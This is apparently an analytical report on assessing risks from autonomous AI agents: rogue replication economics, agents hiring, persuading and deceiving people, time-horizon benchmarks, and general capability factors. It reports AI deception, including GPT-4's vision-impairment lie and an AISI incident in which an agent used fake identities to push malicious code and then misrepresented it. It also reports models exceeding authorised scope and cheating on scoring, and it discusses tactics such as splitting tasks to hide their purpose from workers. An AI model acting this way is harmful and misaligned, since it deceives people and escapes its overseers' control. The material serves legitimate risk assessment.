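A single agent that pays its own running costs is a nuisance, but a growing population of them is a greater worry. Kinniment and colleagues point out that thousands or millions of copies could spend their income on more copies, faster hardware or further training, and that even simple crimes such as ransomware could do serious damage at that scale. METR treats the ability to acquire, pay for and maintain large numbers of GPUs (the chips that run these models) as a component of some extreme risks from autonomous agents.

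A simple model shows what growth requires. Suppose each copy earns *w* a month and costs *c* a month to run, and the population spends all its surplus on new copies, which cost *s* each to set up. Meanwhile, providers and police shut down a share *d* of the copies each month. The monthly growth rate is then

*g = (w − c)/s − d.*

In an invented example, each copy of an agent earns $2,200 a month, and costs $2,000 a month to run and $1,000 to set up. The surplus pays for 20% more copies a month. A population of 100 copies grows to about 314 in a year if defenders shut down 10% a month, but shrinks to about 28 if they shut down 30%.

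Near break-even, small changes in earnings have large effects. If each copy earned $2,400 instead of $2,200, a rise of 9%, the population would grow by 10% a month even with 30% shut down. A modest improvement in a model's freelance work could therefore allow a population to spread when it would otherwise die out, and this would be hard to foresee using a scale that records only the automation rate.

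The formula leaves out several things that would change the result. Copies that compete for the same jobs would push down their own pay, which limits growth through honest work. Shutdowns would also come in clusters, because copies that share a payment method or cloud provider can all be lost at once. Theft would make growth easier, because an agent that runs on hacked servers pays almost nothing for computing. *c* then falls towards zero, and even an agent that earns little from freelance work has a surplus. In that case, the skills that RepliBench groups under money matter less than hacking and staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, Astra was much better at hacking than at evading detection.

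## Can AI agents get people to do what they cannot do themselves?

People can do more for an agent than pass an identity check. A hired worker can collect a parcel or handle laboratory equipment, and an employee can give the agent access to a network that an outsider would have to break into. In the earlier formula *P = m × k × t*, a helper at a supplier raises *m*, and a trained biologist raises both *k* and *t*.

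METR (formerly ARC Evals) counts an agent as acting autonomously even if it hires or manipulates people to do part of a task. Its 2024 protocol covers systems that can complete harmful tasks "without humans being the bottleneck". Assessors who use this definition can't call an agent harmless just because it can't act physically, and they have to find out whether it could get people to act for it.

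### Paying, persuading and deceiving

An agent can pay people to help, persuade them that the request is worthwhile, or deceive them about who is asking and why. It can also combine these, for example by paying a courier and lying about what is in the parcel.

An agent might pay, persuade or deceive people, and each method needs its own test. A payment test should measure whether the agent can find a willing worker, explain the job and check the result. A persuasion test needs a control group, because some people would have agreed anyway. Deception is the hardest to test ethically, because a target who knows about the test can't be fooled in the normal way.

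METR has suggested scoring social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access or information, separately from software development. An average of the two scores could hide that an agent programs well but handles people badly. Developers disagree about how closely to watch these skills. OpenAI has removed persuasion from its framework, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

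### The TaskRabbit episode

The best-known case, from 2023, involves TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives a short version, in which GPT-4 asks a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 replies that it has a vision impairment, and the worker sends the solution.

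The full record in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the model had a lot of human help. Researchers told the model in its prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and interpreted its ambiguous commands generously.

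The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass this to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either, so the researcher replaced the plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and asked about robots only after the site presented a second. The model made up the excuse about its eyesight without a hint from the researcher. The second CAPTCHA expired before the model returned with the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

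The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could tell a plausible lie when someone asked it an awkward question, but weak evidence that it could recruit people. The researchers had chosen the plan and provided the accounts and money, and the job was small and harmless. The worker had also finished the paid job before asking, so we can't tell whether an honest answer would have put them off. ARC Evals allowed this much help to explore what slightly better models might do.

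Newer models need this kind of help less. *HLL* (2026) tests agents on ten types of interactive CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on ordinary pages, though it still made mistakes on some types. On pages with distracting content, GPT-5.4 solved 70% overall, with success rates ranging from 22% to 100% depending on the type. Agents are therefore more likely to need people for physical work, legal identity or inside access than for solving CAPTCHAs.

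### Hiring people through a marketplace

RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. About a third of them (99) came through channels meant for software. The true share of automated listings could be higher, because software can also use the ordinary website, or lower, because a person can use the software channels.

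Some accounts were clearly automated to some degree. One posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system had workers phone a public library to confirm its opening hours and send the results to a web address where software could collect them. An account called "Clawdia" asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a particular door in Barcelona at 19:30. But a person may have set up any of these systems and chosen its purpose, so the listings don't establish that agents were pursuing their own plans.

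The median pay was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar count 35 abusive listings (12% of the total) in one part of the paper and 51 (17%) in another. One listing sought people to open email accounts in bulk at $15 each, and 87 people applied. Another offered $60 an hour to impersonate somebody in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related listing drew 72 applications. Both came through the ordinary website, so the employer may well have been human. Still, the listings suggest that an agent with money could find applicants for dubious work without hiding much about it.

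Applications don't show that people did the work. The paper's totals are inconsistent, but according to its breakdown by channel, employers filled fewer than 1% of the available places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page and did the task, but was never accepted or paid. The sample also covers only the marketplace's first two weeks, when many users were probably trying it out.

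People hired by an AI agent can do physical tasks for it, but they also have their own judgement and can refuse, ask questions or call the police. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the agent gains all their physical abilities. An agent could avoid some refusals, questions and calls to the police by dividing a project so that no worker sees its purpose. In a scenario that Mehta and Deshkumar describe, one worker opens verified accounts and a second uses them to pose as someone else, and neither knows about the other.

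Dividing the work also makes mistakes harder to fix. Workers who don't know what a job is for may not notice that the result is wrong, so the agent has to find faults remotely. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices who knew what they were trying to make and could ask a model for help still rarely finished. Some steps would also reveal a project's purpose, however small the agent made them.

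### AI compared with expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

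The human experts had good reasons to try hard. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
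| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with AI in the same experiment. By that measure, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

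AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

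An agent posing as a human might reveal that it is an AI by sending long, instant replies, but it would lose its advantage over experts if its replies were slower and shorter. It would still be as persuasive as a world-class debater, and so probably more persuasive than most fraudsters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the rest of the difference came from larger gifts. The 6-point difference is more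 relevant to recruiting accomplices, who usually have to say yes or no.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

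### False identities in AISI's July 2026 tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to deceive real people without being told to. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

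In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, where maintainers have to approve changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used these to press one maintainer to approve the code. After a user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed the harmful part was an accident, according to The Record. It also arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

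This deception was far more elaborate than GPT-4's excuse in 2023, and no researcher guided it. The agent chose its targets, invented supporters and responded to suspicion. It also left behind accounts that later agents found and reused, so a false identity could stay in use after the run that created it had ended.

But the deception failed, and one failure is little evidence about how often such attempts would work. A single attempt would usually fail even if one in 20 succeeded. The target was also difficult, since maintainers are used to checking code from strangers. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

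AISI made mistakes in some prompts, which led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agent believed it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were part of a simulation, the case is weaker evidence of a propensity to deceive, but equally strong evidence of capability, because the maintainer was real.

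AISI (2026) has since found that GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on. Some of them do not require persuading anyone, so the higher rate alone is not evidence that Astra is better at manipulating people.

### Recruiting someone for a harmful project

Changing an opinion or raising a donation is much easier than recruiting a criminal accomplice. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had volunteered, risked at most £1 and broke no law. An accomplice in a violent crime risks prison and has good reason to ask who is behind the request. Offering many facts may do little to ease that worry. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that AI, though more persuasive than strangers, may not be more persuasive than people the audience already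 knows and trusts.

A recruiter also has to worry about people who report the approach. Suppose an agent contacts people one at a time, and each agrees with probability *a*, reports it with probability *b*, or does nothing. If the first report ends the project, the chance of recruiting *n* people in time is

*P(recruit n) = (a / (a + b))ⁿ.*

In an invented example, 2% of the people an agent approaches agree to help and 5% report it. The agent has a 29% chance of getting one recruit before anyone reports it, and a 2% chance of getting three. If it becomes twice as persuasive, so that 4% agree, these chances rise to 44% and 9%. Halving the share who report has the same effect. A convincing innocent explanation could therefore help an agent as much as a large gain in persuasiveness, and a test of persuasion alone would miss it.

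An agent that is reported may also lose only one false identity. The agent in AISI's tests considered adopting a new one after the public challenge. Police and online platforms could link the identities, and marketplaces could screen listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. However, they wrote the rules after studying the same listings, and careful criminals could reword their requests.

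The formula doesn't account for recruits who later change their minds. If 5% of recruits drop out each week, 54% are left after 12 weeks. Further conversations could strengthen a recruit's commitment, but they would also give the recruit more chances to notice a contradiction. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effects they found.

No model in these studies had to talk someone into something they recognised as a serious crime, or keep one helper working on a project for weeks. The persuasion experiments used only text, so they don't show how well an agent would do over the phone or on video.

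Researchers could test some of this without asking anyone to commit a crime. A company could recruit employees who agree to occasional security exercises, then have a model and a skilled human each try to get them to break a minor rule, such as lending out a door pass. If the exercise ran for several weeks, with the model writing at human speed, it would test whether AI remains persuasive when people are suspicious and have repeated contact with it. The company should record how many employees report the approach and how many agree to break the rule.

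## Is the length of task an AI can complete a measure of danger?

An agent that can do each step of a project may still fail to do them all in order. Assessors therefore want to test whether general skills work together. The best-known test measures how long a task an agent can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Assessors call the result the agent's time horizon.

To complete a long task, an AI has to plan, because later steps depend on earlier ones, and keep going without losing track of what it has done. It also has to correct its mistakes, since even a low error rate ruins most long projects if nobody fixes the errors. A time horizon of many hours is therefore evidence of all three skills, but we can't tell from it alone which of them improved.

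Task length works as a measure only if the task is a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. The paper's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

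### METR's 2024 scoring protocol

In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause severe harm on its own. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and the times quadruple at each level. The last column below shows the success rates of a hypothetical agent that METR uses to explain the scoring.

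| Level | Human time | Example of a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a quick research question | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Solve a small debugging problem | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fix a faulty Linux server | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a login page and email | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 0.1 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
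| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

Testers average the success rates within each level, add up the seven averages to get a total *L*, and convert it to a horizon in hours:

*H = 4^L / 60.*

For the imaginary agent, *L* = 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, and *H* is about 1.7 hours.

For example, an agent that always succeeds at levels 0 to 2 and always fails above them has a total of 3, which converts to a horizon of 64 minutes, almost exactly where its successes stop. Most agents get worse gradually, so successes on long tasks offset failures on short ones in their score. Adding half a point to *L* doubles the horizon.

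Very different agents can get similar scores. In another of METR's examples, an agent succeeds at 70% of level 1 tasks, and its success rate falls slowly to 20% at level 6. Its horizon is 2.8 hours, longer than the first agent's, even though it often fails at tasks that take a person ten minutes. METR says testers should assume such a score is misleading. The top two levels also contained only one or two tasks, so a single lucky success could raise the score a lot.

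METR chose to measure tasks by how long they take a person, partly because this is fairly objective and lets assessors compare the cost of an agent with the cost of a person. It also expected models to succeed less often on longer tasks if they fail mainly because they make too many errors. But it conceded that human hours are "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model, or of the capabilities that matter for risk.

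The protocol offers one tentative rule for turning scores into risk. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a successor with up to four times the effective computing power, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Above one hour, METR had no mapping from scores to precautions that it felt it could defend. Creating one would first require using a threat model to work out what score a dangerous agent would need. Leading models now have horizons far above an hour, so the rule no longer applies to them.

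A low score was reassuring only about agents that act alone. METR warned that the tests would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad with computers, or one that helped people create a pandemic through technical advice. METR started with general computer tasks because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general.

### The success curve

Kwa and colleagues replaced the seven levels with a curve in 2025. For each model, they estimated how the chance of success falls as the human time *t* increases:

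*P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 0.8:

*t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β).*

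When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a slope (β) of about 0.56 for the logistic curve relating success to the log of task length. If that curve held up to 99% success, GPT-5's horizon there would be about half a minute.

That extrapolation is unreliable. In January 2026, METR published a list of the method's limits by one of its main developers, who says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied and almost perfect tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

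A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be far from 50%. METR gave GPT-5 several attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to misuse a model benefits from trying again only on tasks where the results are mixed.

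How reliable an agent has to be depends on the threat. METR's 2024 protocol averages success over repeated runs because most of its tasks are routine ones that a self-sustaining agent would have to do dependably. An intruder who can easily retry may need only one success. The same time horizon can therefore overstate the danger from a rogue agent and understate the danger from such an intruder. For a task such as building a weapon, METR suggested that testers give the agent ten times the resources and let it decide how to divide them among attempts.

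In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% standard ignores reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. The objection is strong when people use horizons to predict which jobs AI will take over, because an employer usually can't accept failure half the time. It is weaker for attacks that need to work only once.

### How far horizons have grown

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models of the past few years. METR published the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

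| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

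GPT-5's horizon is longer here than at its release because METR changed the tests. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and switched testing software. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance. In March it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

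The trend is more certain than any single value, because the estimates span several orders of magnitude and a 50% error in one model's horizon has little effect on it. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was shorter, at 109 days with the old task suite and 89 days with the new one.

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses a new suite with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Given how wide the earlier intervals were, "a working week" is best read as a rough estimate.

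A horizon of a week refers to tasks that take people a week, not to a week of unattended work by the agent. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Thresholds measured in hours

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a checkpoint based on task length. A model reached it if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic set the checkpoint well below the level at which a model could automate AI research, as an early warning to study the risks of autonomy more closely.

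Such a checkpoint would be hard to apply using METR's measure alone. The interval for GPT-5 runs from two to eight hours, which covers the checkpoint's whole range, so a developer with a similar model couldn't have told whether the model had just entered that range or was about to exceed it. A 50% horizon also doesn't establish success on a "wide range" of tasks, since a model could reach it by doing very well on some kinds of software work and badly on others.

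When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it considered whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive and spread as a rogue agent, or sabotage its developer's work. METR thought a catastrophe by any of these routes was unlikely, partly because GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours, was well short of the ability they would require. The steady trend in horizons also suggested that modest improvements to the model wouldn't close the gap.

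This argument is reasonable for short horizons but weakens as horizons grow. Many steps in rogue replication, such as installing a model on a rented server, take a skilled person much less than a week. To show that a current model can't do these steps, an assessor has to test them directly or point to another obstacle, such as the identity checks that models failed in RepliBench.

A long horizon is also much weaker evidence of danger than a short one is of safety. It doesn't measure whether an agent can get dangerous materials or stay hidden, or whether it would do harm without instructions. In the formula *P = m × k × t*, a longer horizon mainly raises *t*, the chance of overcoming practical faults, and only if those faults resemble the ones in the test.

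### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method in other domains, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting what was on it.

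If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for visual computer use. The ratio comes from older models and may well have shrunk since. But a large gap would matter for a rogue agent, which might have to open accounts through ordinary websites. The gap is even larger for physical work. METR's January list puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software tasks. A software horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could run a laboratory through robots.

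Cybersecurity is closer to software, and AISI's separate horizons for it have grown about as fast as those for software. In May 2026, AISI estimated that METR's 80% software horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The newest models performed above the earlier trend on AISI's cyber tasks.

AISI's simulated company network gives a rough check on these figures. The newer Claude Mythos Preview finished that 20-hour attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which fits METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model. But neither set of tests included defenders, and the time a task takes a human doesn't account for the chance that somebody notices the attack after the first hour.

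Success rates vary widely by task, even within one company's research. A November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running models. Sabotage and going rogue would require success at different tasks on that list.

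### Clean tests and messy work

METR designs its tasks so that a computer can score them and a newcomer can understand them without background. Most real work is messier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues themselves listed: none of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake does lasting damage in very few.

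These differences matter even more for judging danger than for predicting office work. An intruder has to deal with defenders and may get only one chance, and a rogue agent has to ration its money. A model could do well on METR's tasks without showing that it can do any of this. But attackers can look for victims with old, unguarded systems, which makes the job more like METR's tasks.

Witkin thinks the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He also objects that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its peers. METR says most of the times come from paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. According to the January list, errors in human times hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. This is a good defence of the trend, but a weaker one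 of the recent acceleration, which depends on the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. If it consistently overestimated those times, recent models would look more capable than they are.

The company data allow a comparison between benchmarks and real work. At OpenAI, the estimated success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably two or three hours in October, compared with about a working week for leading models on METR's tests.

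In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He calculates horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the benchmark and the forecasts that rely on it badly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

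Part of this gap comes from how people measure the time a task takes. METR's contractors are new to each task, and Naam says that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's contractors more than two hours. A tenfold difference would account for most of the gap at 50% success, but would leave a factor of three or four unexplained at 80%. The rest plausibly comes from messy work, where agents fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

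For some threats, the better measure is how long a task takes someone new to the system. An intruder in a company's network, for example, is as new to it as a contractor is to an unfamiliar program. How long the task takes an expert is more relevant when a model sabotages its own developer's research, because the model would be working among experts.

Work that requires judgement has been harder for models than work that a computer can check. In METR's November suite, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch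 AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capability index.

These results are some evidence that current models could not run a novel scientific project alone. They are weaker evidence that models could not carry out cyberattacks, where an agent can check for itself whether an exploit has worked.

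### The ceiling of the test suite

Testers need enough tasks that a model fails to find where its success rate falls to 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite, which is why the upper end of its interval reached 66 hours. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact for the same reason. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the enlarged suite.

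Marcus replies that the suite is still far from saturated if testers require 80% or 95% success. Naam's version of METR's chart supports him in part, since it puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. But a stricter success rate doesn't remove the need for harder tasks, because the 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can become flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at short ones.

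Longer tasks are expensive to build, and it isn't obvious what a month-long task should involve. People who work on a project for a month usually consult colleagues and a manager. METR's earlier suites had no tasks in which the agent talks with a person as it works, so it is unclear whether a one-month horizon would mean doing the project alone or with the usual feedback.

METR has therefore also started to use other measures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours and about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.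 The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

An agent's cost relative to a human's is a useful measure for threats in which AI competes with skilled staff, such as runaway AI research. It is less useful for threats from criminal groups that can't hire good engineers at any price, because an agent that costs more than an engineer may still be the best help these groups can get.

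For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied mainly on five difficult tasks, which it ran over ten working days in September. They included a version of the same contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Because this question comes directly from a threat model, its answer is easier to turn into a decision about safeguards than a task length in hours. But five tasks can't provide a scale for comparing models across years.

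### When the model cheats

Horizons also depend on how testers treat cheating. Some agents get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding the score.

Whether cheating counted as failure or success made little difference to the estimates when cheating was rare, but it made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's estimates ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered none of them robust. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

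When a model cheats on tasks, its time horizon is a poor measure of danger whether cheating is scored as success or failure. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Scoring it as failure may hide ability, because the model might have been able to finish the task honestly. It also lowers a model's horizon for breaking rules. Two models could both score 11 hours, one because it can't do longer tasks and the other because it cheats on them, and the second would be riskier to leave unattended. Assessors therefore need to report how often a model cheated alongside its horizon, and to fix the flaws it exploited and rerun the affected tasks.

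## Does one general capability factor predict performance on dangerous tasks?

A time horizon summarizes a model's ability in one number, using tasks that differ mainly in length. Researchers can also get one number by giving many models a wide range of tests and looking for a factor common to all the scores. If dangerous skills closely followed that factor, assessors could learn a lot about how dangerous a model is from ordinary tests of mathematics, reading and programming. The evidence supports this for knowledge of dangerous subjects, as long as the models differ widely in scale. The evidence is much weaker for comparing the leading models or predicting whether a model will agree to help.

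### How factor analysis works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Factor analysis expresses this idea as an equation for each test score:

*Score = λ × f + s + e.*

Here *f* is the model's level on the shared factor, and λ (the test's loading) is how strongly scores on the test depend on that factor. The specific part *s* is whatever makes the model better or worse at the test than expected from its general level, and *e* is noise, such as lucky guesses. Researchers see only the scores, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between tests, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

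Researchers usually rescale the scores so that every test has the same spread. The factor then accounts for a share λ² of the differences between models on a test, where λ is the test's loading, and two tests that share only the factor correlate at the product of their loadings. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 and a virology test has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 81% of the differences in mathematics and 64% in virology, and the two tests correlate at 0.72. If the virology loading were only 0.3, the factor would account for 9% of the differences in virology, and a model's mathematics score would be almost no help in predicting its virology score.

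Some studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. It doesn't separate ability from noise, but it usually gives similar results when all the tests correlate strongly.

### One factor or three

The first study to apply factor analysis to language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than one. The researchers analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in performance. The factor model fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced similar factors.

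The three factors were partly related, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, but training could raise one while lowering another. Instruction-tuned models tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on language modelling.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a much stronger general factor. Across 591 models and 12 tests, every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average. The general factor had a mean loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. They had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, but found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

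More recent data also support a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and that every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict to the choice of tests and models, which is plausible. Burnell and colleagues included several direct tests of next-word prediction, which formed their own factor, while Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests from one collection of exam-style questions. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have inflated their general factor. A set of tests that doesn't include hacking or laboratory troubleshooting also can't show whether those skills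 depend on the same factor.

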